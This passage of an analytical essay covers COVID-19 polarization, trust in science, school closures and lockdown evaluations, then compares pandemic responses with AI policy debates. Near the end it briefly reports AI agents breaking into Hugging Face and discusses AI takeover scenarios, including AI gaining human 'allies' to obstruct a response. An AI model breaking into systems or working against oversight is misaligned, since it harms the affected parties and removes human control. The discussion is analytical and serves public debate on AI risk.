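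Little evidence comes from outside North America and Europe. The systematic review *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* included only nine studies, four from the United States and five from Europe. Each study covered a single period, so they can't show whether polarization came before the behaviour.

### How Canada's parties agreed

Canadian politicians did not split over COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, although the divide between their parties had been growing and Canadians saw much of the same media as Americans. Merkley and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets by members of the federal parliament from 1 January to 28 March and read all 1,260 that mentioned the disease. Members of the three main parties promoted distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions. None of them suggested that the danger was exaggerated, spread false cures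 or compared the virus to flu.

The public was similarly united. People in towns that voted Conservative searched for "coronavirus" on Google about as much as people in other towns of similar size and wealth. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, Merkley and colleagues found no significant differences between supporters of the three parties in how serious they thought the disease was or how much they kept their distance, after adjusting for ideology and demographics.

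Ideology still made some difference in Canada, even without conflicting cues from politicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most consistently left-wing Canadians rated the seriousness of COVID-19 at 0.87 and the most right-wing at 0.71. Right-wing people also did less of their work and socialising online, although they avoided crowds just as much. In the United States, cues from politicians probably widened a difference of this kind rather than creating it.

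Merkley and colleagues describe the agreement but don't explain it. One likely reason is that the Liberals governed nationally while conservative premiers ran Ontario and Alberta and had to impose their own restrictions, so neither side could easily blame the other for the restrictions. The federal Conservatives were also in opposition, so unlike the American president, they had no earlier reassurances to defend.

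The study ended weeks into the first lockdown, and the parties' agreement later partly broke down. By early 2022, some Conservative members of parliament were supporting truck drivers who had come to Ottawa to protest vaccine mandates. Canada's example shows that parties can agree at the start of an emergency, when speed matters most, but it does not show that they can sustain that agreement for two years.

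### Trust before and after 2020

American conservatives were losing trust in science long before COVID-19. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* describes research by the sociologist Gordon Gauchat, who found that from 1974 to 2010 trust stayed fairly stable among liberals and moderates but declined steadily among conservatives. No single event or topic accounted for the decline.

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In January 2019, 86% had at least a fair amount, though Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to report "a great deal" (43% to 27%). The table shows the share with at least a fair amount since then. Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

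| Pew survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2024 | 76% | 66% | 88% |

The partisan gap in confidence in scientists grew from 6 points to 25 and then narrowed slightly. Most Republicans still had a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

Trust in doctors seems to have fallen much more. Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 440,000 Americans in all 50 states and found that the share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. It fell in every social group they examined, not only among Republicans. However, their figure includes only people who chose the strongest answer. It therefore drops when someone moves from "a lot" of trust to "some", whereas a similar move from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" would not change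 Pew's figure.

April 2020 was also an unusual starting point, because people were grateful to hospital staff who were risking their lives. Gallup, which has asked about the medical system for much longer, found that 36% of Americans expressed high confidence in it in 2019, 51% in 2020 and 34% in 2023. Most of the fall after 2020 returned confidence to its pre-pandemic level. Perlis and colleagues have no figure for 2019, so part of the decline they measured may also be the end of a temporary rise.

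Elsewhere there is little sign of a general collapse in trust. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country's average was below the midpoint, and the United States was above the international average. A single survey can't show whether trust had fallen since 2019, but after three years of the pandemic most people in most countries still trusted scientists.

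People on the right tended to trust scientists less in the United States and some other Western countries. Cologna and colleagues found the opposite in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. Right-wing views therefore do not inevitably produce distrust of scientists, and whether they do probably depends on what a country's right-wing leaders say about scientists.

### Does trust change what people do?

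During the pandemic, people who trusted scientists took more precautions. Many researchers and officials concluded that raising trust would raise compliance, but a third factor, such as party, could produce the same pattern. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of Democrats trust scientists and 85% get vaccinated, while 60% of Republicans trust scientists and 55% get vaccinated, and that trust makes no difference to vaccination within either party. If the parties are equal in size, 73% of people who trust scientists will be vaccinated, compared with 61% of those who don't, a 12-point difference due entirely to party.

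Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested whether trust in scientists affects which precautions people intend to take. In three experiments in Germany, 3,761 people read ten real statements about COVID-19 by well-known scientists and learned after each whether it had turned out to be correct. To vary trust, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either eight correct statements and two wrong ones, or the reverse. None of the statements concerned masks, vaccines or other precautions. Participants then said how much they trusted scientists and which precautions they intended to take.

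Seeing mostly correct statements raised trust by 0.60 standard deviations on average. The table compares the effect of these statements on people's intentions with the correlation between trust and intentions among 906 people who had read no statements.

| Intention | Correlation with trust | Effect of raising trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a distance | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Wash hands | 0.34 | +0.01 |
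| Wear a mask | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Get vaccinated | 0.61 | −0.06 |

If the correlation between trust and the intention to get vaccinated were entirely due to the effect of trust, raising trust by 0.60 should have raised that intention by about 0.37 (0.60 × 0.61). The actual effect plausibly lay between −0.18 and 0.07, far below that. In the first experiment, the people with higher trust were slightly less willing to be vaccinated. Wingen and colleagues checked whether reading about scientists' mistakes had frightened people into taking precautions, which might have hidden an effect of trust, and found no sign that it had.

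The result is strong evidence that a quick boost to trust does not make people more cautious. It is weaker evidence about trust built up over years. A participant who has just read eight failed predictions may report less trust today but return to their usual level by next week. Many participants had also settled their views before the first two experiments, in mid-2021, because unvaccinated people had been hearing about the vaccines for months. To avoid this problem, the third experiment used an imaginary future pandemic. It also found no effect, but it was a smaller experiment.

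Wingen and colleagues suggest that scientists may not need to worry so much about speaking too early, since wrong statements lowered trust without changing intentions. This goes too far, because ten statements in an online survey are a poor substitute for two years of contradicted advice. Trust may also matter beyond immediate precautions, for example in whether people accept a health agency's budget or powers.

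Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, come closer to measuring lasting trust. Conway-Moore and colleagues reviewed 16 of them, nearly all about COVID-19. In general, people who distrusted governments, scientists or doctors at the start were less likely to be vaccinated or follow the rules later. For example, among about 81,000 French adults, people undecided about vaccination who came to trust the government between November 2020 and July 2021 were more likely to have been vaccinated by the end than those who still distrusted it. But trust and vaccination were both measured in July 2021, so some people may have come to trust the government because their vaccination went well.

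A survey in nine countries, also covered by the review, found that trust in scientists predicted people's intention to get vaccinated more clearly than it predicted whether they did. In the five EU countries surveyed, trust had no detectable relationship with actual vaccination. That could be because vaccination became routine there, or because rules and access mattered more than trust in scientists.

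Vaccination also varied with whom people trusted. Among 492 Americans, those who highly trusted the Trump White House as a source of information in March 2020 had about a quarter of the other participants' odds of being vaccinated by November 2021. If half of the others were vaccinated, for example, about 19% of those who highly trusted the White House would have been. People who trusted the CDC were more likely to be vaccinated. The researchers adjusted for age, race, income and education but not for party, so trust in Trump's White House may simply have identified Republicans. In Detroit, trust in government health officials was associated with more vaccination among Black residents and less among white residents. "Trust in government" evidently means different things to different people, so an agency that tried to raise it in general could not be sure of the effect.

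Trust in one's own doctor may be more useful than trust in government. Among 211 older voters in South Dakota, trust in physicians predicted who got a booster, but trust in government did not. The estimated chance of getting one rose from 69% for people who scored 10 out of 25 on trust in physicians to 98% for those who scored 25. This was a small study in one state, and people who trust doctors probably also see them more often. Elder and O'Brian's finding that Americans on the right now trust their own doctors less is worrying because it could affect the treatment of heart disease and diabetes as well as the response to epidemics.

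Conway-Moore and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for COVID-19 vaccines and precautions and very low for other vaccines, and they do not claim that distrust caused the behaviour. They still recommend building trust before and during a health campaign. Their evidence is compatible with the German experiments if trust built slowly affects behaviour but brief changes in trust do not, or if trust never mattered much and both trust and precautions depended on something else, such as party or a general suspicion of authority. Either way, a campaign to restore trust in science during an epidemic is unlikely to produce much caution within a month.

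### Messages, policies, party cues and outcomes

The mistakes described in earlier sections can't explain why trust fell more among Republicans than Democrats unless something made Republicans judge those mistakes more harshly. Messages can reduce trust, as the German experiments showed. But Pew found in late April 2020, about three weeks after the CDC reversed its advice on masks, that 85% of Republicans still had confidence in scientists. Democrats heard the same reversal, herd immunity figures and denials about airborne spread, and by October 2024 their confidence had slipped by only three points.

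Policies are a better explanation, since people who opposed closures and mandates had reason to resent the scientists who recommended them, and politicians and courts later turned against many of the restrictions. A study of 1,130 Poles, included in the review by Conway-Moore and colleagues, found that when people grew more afraid that pandemic limits on their freedom would become permanent, they later took fewer precautions. When people took fewer precautions, they also later grew more afraid, so they may partly have adopted the fear to justify what they were already doing. American states imposed very different restrictions, so a careful comparison of trust between strict and lenient states would help separate the effect of living under a policy from the effect of hearing a politician attack it.

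Party cues fit the overall pattern best because they explain why the two parties reacted so differently to the same scientists, and why right-wing people in other countries did not always lose trust. The evidence is indirect, because Flores and colleagues tested the effect of cues on support for a policy, not on trust. Trust among conservatives had also declined over a long period before 2010, so politicians were encouraging a distrust that already existed.

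Disappointing outcomes, such as vaccinated people catching Omicron, could also have lowered trust. But Democrats were more likely to be vaccinated, so they had more chances to be disappointed in this way, and they kept their confidence. Outcomes may explain more of the decline in trust in physicians and hospitals, which affected every group. People of all parties had operations postponed and could not visit dying relatives. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of these experiences from the effect of fading gratitude after spring 2020.

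American opinion on AI does not yet divide so clearly by party. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Sponsorship in Congress is less balanced. Of the three major federal proposals that *Transformer* described, the FRONTIER Act comes from Lori Trahan and the MONITOR Act from Adam Schiff, both Democrats, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. The experiment by Flores and colleagues suggests that voters who agree about the speed of AI could still split over a bill once they learn which party proposed it, and that more Republican sponsors would help prevent this. The current agreement may also not last, since Republicans and Democrats were only six points apart in their confidence in scientists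 in April 2020. But people who think AI is moving too fast may not support any particular law, so the poll doesn't show how much the parties' voters agree on legislation now.

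## The backlash against lockdowns and school closures

Republicans who came to distrust scientists often resented the closures and mandates that scientists had recommended, and some of that resentment was justified, most clearly over long school closures. By the summer of 2020 there was fairly good evidence that primary schools could reopen with precautions, yet many American schools taught remotely into 2021. The first lockdowns are harder to judge, because they reduced infections but governments imposed them without working out what harm they would do or how they would end.

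### What was known about schools by summer 2020

In April 2020, school and university closures affected more than 1.5 billion students, roughly nine in ten worldwide. Governments had reason to close schools, because children spread influenza efficiently, most pandemic plans were for influenza, and nobody yet knew whether children spread the new virus as efficiently.

The British government decided on 18 March to close schools to most pupils. *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a summary of Hallett's findings by the campaign group Children's Rights Alliance for England, contrasts this hasty decision with the longer deliberation over a London lockdown. Ministers had little evidence that closing schools would slow infections, and nobody formally assessed the effect on children. Hallett accepts that ministers may have felt they had no time in a desperate crisis, but thinks they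 should have commissioned an assessment as soon as they could.

Better evidence on school closures arrived within weeks. Denmark reopened schools to younger children on 15 April and Norway followed later that month, and neither saw infections surge. In May, Norway's public health institute judged that the country could possibly have controlled the virus without closing schools. The prime minister, Erna Solberg, said she had probably made many of her decisions out of fear.

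Israel fared worse. It returned to full classes in May, and one Jerusalem secondary school soon had an outbreak that infected more than 150 pupils and 25 staff. Classrooms were crowded, and pupils had been excused from wearing masks during a heatwave.

Some American data also seemed to favour closure. Auger and colleagues (2020) estimated in *JAMA* that when states closed their schools, new cases fell by 62% a week relative to what would otherwise have happened. But the states had closed schools within days of imposing many other restrictions, so the study could not isolate the effect of closing schools. By July, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Academies both wanted districts to prioritise in-person teaching. The National Academies put younger children and those with special needs first.

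Countries then went very different ways.

| Country | When schools were closed to most pupils |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Open throughout for most pupils under 16, with some local closures |
| Denmark | Mid-March 2020, with the youngest back after a month. Closed again that winter |
| France | Mid-March 2020, with a gradual return from 11 May. Open during the autumn lockdown |
| England | 20 March 2020, with some year groups back in June and the rest in September. Closed again from 5 January to 8 March 2021 |
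| United States | March 2020 to the summer almost everywhere. Many large districts stayed remote until spring 2021 |
| Uganda | March 2020 to January 2022, with partial returns for some year groups |

President Trump demanded in July 2020 that American schools reopen, which made reopening a partisan issue. The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that a district's politics and the strength of its teachers' union were better predictors of whether it reopened that autumn than its infection rate was. In some cities, restaurant dining resumed before classroom teaching did.

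### What pupils lost

Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*. On average, pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations. That sounds small, but pupils typically gain only about 0.4 standard deviations in a whole school year, so the loss amounts to

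0.14 / 0.4 = 0.35

or about 35% of a year's learning. Losses were larger in mathematics than in reading, and larger for poorer children. The review had no studies from low-income countries such as Uganda, where schools were closed longest and few families could get lessons online.

Closures did not cause all of this, since pupils also missed school because they were ill, isolating or bereaved. The effect of closures is clearer in the Netherlands, where pupils sat national exams just before and just after an eight-week closure. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) found a loss of 0.08 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a school year. That is about as long as the closure itself, so the average pupil learned almost nothing at home, despite the country's excellent internet access. In the United States, pass rates in mathematics fell much less in districts that taught in person than in nearby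 districts that taught remotely.

Sweden's results are mixed. A study of primary school reading tests found no loss, as one would expect if school closures caused the learning losses elsewhere. But Swedish 15-year-olds scored about 20 points lower in mathematics on the international PISA tests in 2022 than in 2018, while the average fall across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was about 15 points. Keeping schools open evidently did not protect every pupil, although the PISA results may also reflect changes unrelated to the pandemic.

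When schools closed, children lost lessons and also contact with adults who might notice abuse. Hallett found that the closures made children at risk less visible. Incidents of death or serious harm to babies under one in England were 31% higher from April to September 2020 than a year earlier. Babies don't go to school, so if restrictions caused that rise, it counts against lockdown as a whole rather than against school closures.

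### How much open schools spread the virus

Sweden also provided a natural experiment on transmission. In March 2020 it moved upper-secondary pupils to remote teaching but kept lower-secondary schools open. *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* (Vlachos, Hertegård and Svaleryd, 2021) compared the two groups' families and teachers. Parents whose children were in open schools had 17% higher odds of a confirmed infection. Compared with teachers who worked remotely, teachers in open schools had about twice the odds, and their partners also had higher odds.

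Open schools therefore spread the virus, mostly to the adults who worked in them. Teachers who resisted returning were right that there was a danger, but governments could have reduced it with ventilation, smaller groups and, from early 2021, vaccination, without keeping every child at home. The children were at little risk. Hallett reports that 81% of British deaths involving COVID-19 up to February 2022 were among people aged 70 or over.

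The case for closing schools weakened as the months passed. The first weeks of a closure did each child little harm and gave officials time when they knew almost nothing. A year later, the lost learning had accumulated, and officials knew much more about who was at risk. Closing schools in March 2020 was defensible as a short precaution, but it was not defensible to keep primary schools shut the following winter in places where bars and restaurants were open. Karl Lauterbach, then Germany's health minister and one of its more cautious politicians, said in 2023 that the long school closures had been a mistake.

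### Beaches and vaccine mandates

Some outdoor closures look even worse. In April 2020, officials in San Clemente, California, filled a skate park with sand to keep people out, and later that month the governor closed Orange County's beaches. In a 2021 review, Bulfone and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of reported infections had happened outdoors, and that the odds of transmission were almost 19 times higher indoors. The underlying studies were few and varied, but the difference was large. The mistake happened partly because officials denied airborne spread. Those who thought the virus travelled in droplets between people standing close together had no strong reason to think crowds were safer outdoors.

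Vaccine mandates are harder to judge because they partly worked. Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) studied six countries that required proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter places such as restaurants. Vaccinations rose after the rule in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, but not clearly in Denmark or Germany. The argument that mandates protected other people weakened once Omicron was infecting many vaccinated people. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular tests, though it allowed a mandate for health workers.

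### Verdicts on the first lockdown

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that governments locked down despite doubts raised in their own pre-pandemic plans, and never gave the public an honest account of the costs. Macedo and Lee stress that states run by Democrats, which mostly kept restrictions longer, had no clear advantage in COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived.

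Lee and Macedo made part of this case earlier, in *Restoring Trust in Public Health* (2024). They wrote that by autumn 2020 there was evidence that non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs and vaccines) were "enormously costly and of doubtful effectiveness". They also asked why the NIH had not commissioned good studies of whether masks or school closures worked. The question is fair, since officials had months to run trials, and many disputes about these measures persist because so few took place.

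Critics of the book object that comparing states cannot show what would have happened with no restrictions anywhere. New York and New Jersey had severe first waves largely because the virus was already widespread when they closed. People also stayed at home without being ordered to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) compared neighbouring areas of the United States under different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by 60%, and that legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. If that is right, the orders prevented fewer infections than their defenders believe and did less economic damage than their opponents believe.

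The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reached a more favourable verdict in August 2023. Its reviewers concluded that packages of measures, introduced early and strictly, had clearly reduced infections, and that they worked best when infections were still low. Most of the evidence was observational. The reviewers did not set out to weigh this benefit against the harms of the measures, so their conclusion is compatible with much of what Macedo and Lee say.

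Hallett comes closest to an overall judgement. She rejects the criticism that Britain's governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020, saying that they had "clear and compelling advice" to do so and that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. She also estimates that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives, which supports the case for lockdown. But she thinks that earlier action might have made the lockdown unnecessary, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to learn enough to avoid lockdowns in future. Heneghan and Jefferson complain that she states conclusions such as "too little, too late" without justifying them thoroughly. Their complaint is fair when applied to the costs of lockdown, because she finds that ministers neglected these costs but does not weigh them against the lives saved.

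Ministers neglected the harms of restrictions partly because of how they took advice. Boris Johnson confirmed that he had not considered any equality impact assessments when he imposed or eased restrictions. Scientific advisers did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who helped to model the epidemic, told the Hallett inquiry that his group had been slow to examine lockdowns in early March because it was unclear whether such measures were politically acceptable.

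SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single consensus view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, who had warned Scotland's chief medical officer in January, thought this narrowed the options that ministers considered. Hallett judges that the consensus approach worked on balance, but she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and to set out a range of options. According to the summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), she also wants other technical advice to be published on the same principles as scientific advice, so that people can see what else influenced a decision.

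Simple messages also had drawbacks. "Stay at home" persuaded people to comply, but it may have discouraged some from seeking medical help. In autumn 2020 England limited gatherings to six people and, for "clarity and simplicity", included children in the count, although SAGE and some ministers wanted to exempt them. Scotland exempted children under 12 from its version of the rule, and Wales had already exempted those under 11 from social distancing.

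### Leaving lockdown

None of the four governments had a strategy for leaving lockdown when they entered it. Three weeks later the British government announced five tests for easing restrictions, including a "sustained and consistent" fall in deaths and confidence that a second peak would not overwhelm hospitals. It attached no numbers to the tests, so nobody outside government could tell when they would be met.

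England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. None of the UK's governments had planned properly for a second wave. In September, Johnson heard the case against lockdown from dissenting scientists and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. England then adopted restrictions too weak to stop the virus, and locked down again on 5 November. The inquiry thinks a short "circuit breaker" in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the second lockdown. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures that autumn and did not need a nationwide lockdown at that point.

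The government did better in 2021. In February it published a plan for England with four steps, at least five weeks apart, and four tests to pass before each one. The tests covered the progress of vaccination, its effect on serious illness, the pressure on hospitals and the risk from new variants. When Delta spread, ministers postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July. The tests still left room for judgement, but people knew what the government was waiting for, and the postponement followed from a condition it had announced in February.

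### Telling an excessive precaution from a successful one

In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used "prevention paradox" to mean that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. During COVID-19 people used the term for a different problem, which New Zealand faced after its lockdown, when there were so few deaths that the danger was hard to see. Disaster is also absent after an unnecessary precaution, so its absence alone doesn't show that a precaution was needed.

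A calculation with invented figures shows why closer study of the place that took the precaution doesn't help much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is, a region that takes the precaution has a 90% chance of few deaths, and a similar region that doesn't has a 10% chance. If the danger is not real, both regions have a 95% chance of few deaths.

| What happens | Probability that the danger was real |
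|---|---|
| Few deaths in the region that took the precaution | 49% |
| Few deaths in the region that did not | 10% |
| Many deaths in the region that did not | 95% |

The first result barely changes the probability, while the other two change it substantially. An evaluator therefore needs a comparison region that is similar in other respects.

The usual way to assess lockdowns is to compare Sweden with its neighbours, but the result depends on the period measured. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had reported about five times as many deaths per head as Denmark and about ten times as many as Norway. But over 2020–2022, its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. Swedes avoided one another voluntarily, and their government banned large gatherings, so Sweden's death rate is not evidence of what would have happened if people had carried on as normal. An official Swedish commission concluded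 in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the country should have acted more forcefully in February and March 2020.

Even a good comparison shows only whether the precaution was needed, not whether it was reasonable to take. Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than did those who were not told an outcome, even when the outcome was false.

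In hindsight, a risky policy can also look wise just because it turned out well. In the second half of 2021, the four British governments relied on vaccines and kept few restrictions. The inquiry warns that if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants, the consequences "would have been disastrous". The policy turned out tolerably well, though more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 in that wave.

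School closures have to be judged by what officials knew when they decided. By that standard, the closures of March 2020 were much easier to justify than those of the following winter, because Denmark and Norway had reopened their schools in between. It helps if officials write down beforehand what they expect to happen with and without a precaution, and what result would make them end it. They can then show later that they kept to their own terms, rather than having to defend an open-ended restriction to people who can see its harms but not its benefits.

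### Laws that limit health officials

*The Washington Post* (2023) counted at least 30 US states, nearly all with Republican-led legislatures, that had passed laws limiting public health powers since 2020. Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 in September 2021.

In May 2021 Pennsylvania voters limited a governor's emergency declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. An Ohio law from the same year lets legislators cancel state health orders, and North Dakota barred state officials from ordering people to wear masks. In 2025 Idaho prohibited most businesses, schools and public bodies from requiring vaccines or other medical treatments.

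Some of these limits resemble what Hallett recommends. She wants time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on how ministers have used them, and Pennsylvania's rule forces a governor to justify an emergency every three weeks. A ban on mask orders is different because it applies to any future disease, even an airborne virus that kills mainly children. Legislators who thought officials had used this power for too long could have set conditions for its use instead of removing it.

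After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In February 2025 he barred federal funding for schools that required COVID-19 vaccination. That July his administration rejected new amendments to the international health rules, and in August the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines like Pfizer and BioNTech's. These decisions go far beyond lockdowns and school closures. Ending vaccine research does not prevent another long school closure, and may make one more likely, since vaccines finally allowed governments to lift restrictions.

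A slowdown in AI development would also need conditions for starting and ending. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. This gives every restriction a condition for ending, which Britain's first lockdown lacked. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed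 shared measures but objected that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think the limit would be worth having, but warn that companies would go on discovering better training methods while it was in force and could catch up very quickly once it was relaxed. England eased its first lockdown without planning for a second wave, and companies that agree to a limit would need to decide beforehand how gradually to lift it.

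## How the COVID-19 comparison is used in the AI debate, and where it breaks down

People use COVID-19 to argue for opposite conclusions about AI. Some say AI today is like the virus in February 2020, when a few people saw what was coming and most dismissed them. Others say alarm about AI is like the fear that led to long closures and mandates. Both sides can point to real failures, since governments acted too slowly at first and kept some restrictions too long, so the pandemic alone can't show which mistake people are making about AI.

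### AI in its February 2020

Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, asked what the pandemic implied for a "slow takeoff", in which AI advances gradually. Under the definition she used, the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

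Krakovna used COVID-19 to argue that without more competent institutions, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one. A slow takeoff would give institutions time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious, but in her view they had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but did not adapt those lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic was in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March, many people called the virus "overblown", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical.

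Krakovna's argument assumes only that governments would handle both dangers in similar ways, not that AI would behave like a virus. Commenters on the essay disputed that assumption. One pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for COVID-19 but would be fast enough if there were several years' warning of the danger from AI. Krakovna replied that the years before 2020 were the better comparison for a slow takeoff. That reply is convincing, and governments' record in those years is poor, as Britain's unfinished work after Exercise Cygnus shows.

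The same commenter observed that people can decide not to build a dangerous AI system, whereas they cannot stop every new disease from arising. That difference should make prevention easier, but someone profits from building the system, and another commenter expected dangerous AI to find human "allies" who would obstruct any response. A third commenter thought AI's effects would be obvious to everyone long before a crisis, unlike those of a virus that appeared from nowhere. Krakovna answered that people with household robots might conclude that the robots weren't trying to take over and that the fears were therefore overblown.

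She later noted some evidence on the other side: governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Institutions may therefore improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to ones they have already faced. She also complained that nobody had treated a possible laboratory leak as a reason to restrict risky virus research. According to Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, the Trump administration has since made such experiments harder to conduct. Governments can therefore act on a warning sign, even if years late.

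Far more people came across the comparison through Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told readers to think back to February 2020 and said AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". His main concern was jobs. He said AI already did the technical work of his own job, building and testing whole apps while he was away from his computer, and he expected lawyers, accountants and others to have the same experience within a few years. The post had 76.5 million views on X within days, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site.

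Shumer's best defence of the warning was that "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening, people deserve to know", as quoted in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. The cost rule for precautions can be applied to his advice to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI for six months, or about 180 hours in total. If the chance of disruption is 20% and the practice has no other benefit, it is worthwhile if it would save a person more than 900 hours of pay (180 / 0.2), or about five months of full-time work, when the disruption comes. A saving that large is plausible for a junior programmer but not for a hospital nurse, and Shumer later said that nurses need not worry.

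His critics attacked the comparison from several directions. The broadcaster John Coogan objected that COVID-19 infections followed a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off (Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*). On such a curve

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *I* / *K*)

where *r* is the initial growth rate, *I* the number of infections so far and *K* the ceiling. When infections have reached 1% of the ceiling, they are still growing at 99% of the initial rate. Nobody in February 2020 could have seen the ceiling in the data, and it was high enough for millions of people to die. So the existence of a ceiling is no comfort unless it is low, and Coogan himself thinks AI has a great deal of room to grow. His better objection is that anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, while AI will reach some jobs long before others and bottlenecks will give people time to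 adjust.

Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, adds that the virus was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI reaches people through markets, regulation and purchasing decisions. This is a good reason to expect jobs to change more slowly than daily life did in March 2020. It is less reassuring about loss of control, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone buying them first.

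The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the post "weaponized hype" and complained that Shumer gave no data on how often AI-written apps contain errors (Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*). He also noted that a METR benchmark Shumer cited measures the length of coding task that a model completes only half the time. Those are fair criticisms of the evidence, but they concerned the models of February 2026, and Shumer's claim was about where the models were heading. Ten months later, AI was much more capable, though most people's lives had not changed as abruptly as they did in the spring of 2020.

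### AI alarm as a repeat of COVID-19

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, made the opposite comparison in June 2023. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said that the movement against AI had "interesting psychological similarities to some of the COVID hysteria". He argued that people reason worse when they panic, assuming the worst case, ignoring possible benefits and changing sides for partisan reasons, and that governments then write laws while everyone is frightened. He added that a precautionary approach would have blocked earlier technologies, from fire to microchips, and left people much worse off.

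Panic impairs judgement, but one of Andreessen's own stories shows how hard panic is to recognise at the time. Early in 2020 his firm put up signs saying "no handshakes", and he recalls news outlets attacking him as a xenophobe. People mocked a reasonable precaution as hysteria before they adopted much stronger ones. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether people would see the COVID-19 response differently if hundreds of millions had died. Andreessen replied that hysteria degrades rationality, but that doesn't explain how anyone could have known in advance that the toll would be lower.

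He also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypotheses. When Thompson asked what would change his own mind, he replied by asking whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". The Hugging Face break-in was nothing like that, but it should count as some evidence of risk. If only an AI takeover counted, the evidence would come too late to use, as the evidence from crowded hospitals did in 2020.

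Writing for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank critical of lockdowns, Roger Bate argues that COVID-19 showed how institutions behave once they describe a threat as existential: they become overconfident, treat dissent as immoral and hold on to emergency powers (*How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*). He does not deny that AI could be dangerous. Only governments and international bodies could restrain it, yet he thinks their recent conduct gives the least reason to trust them with that power.

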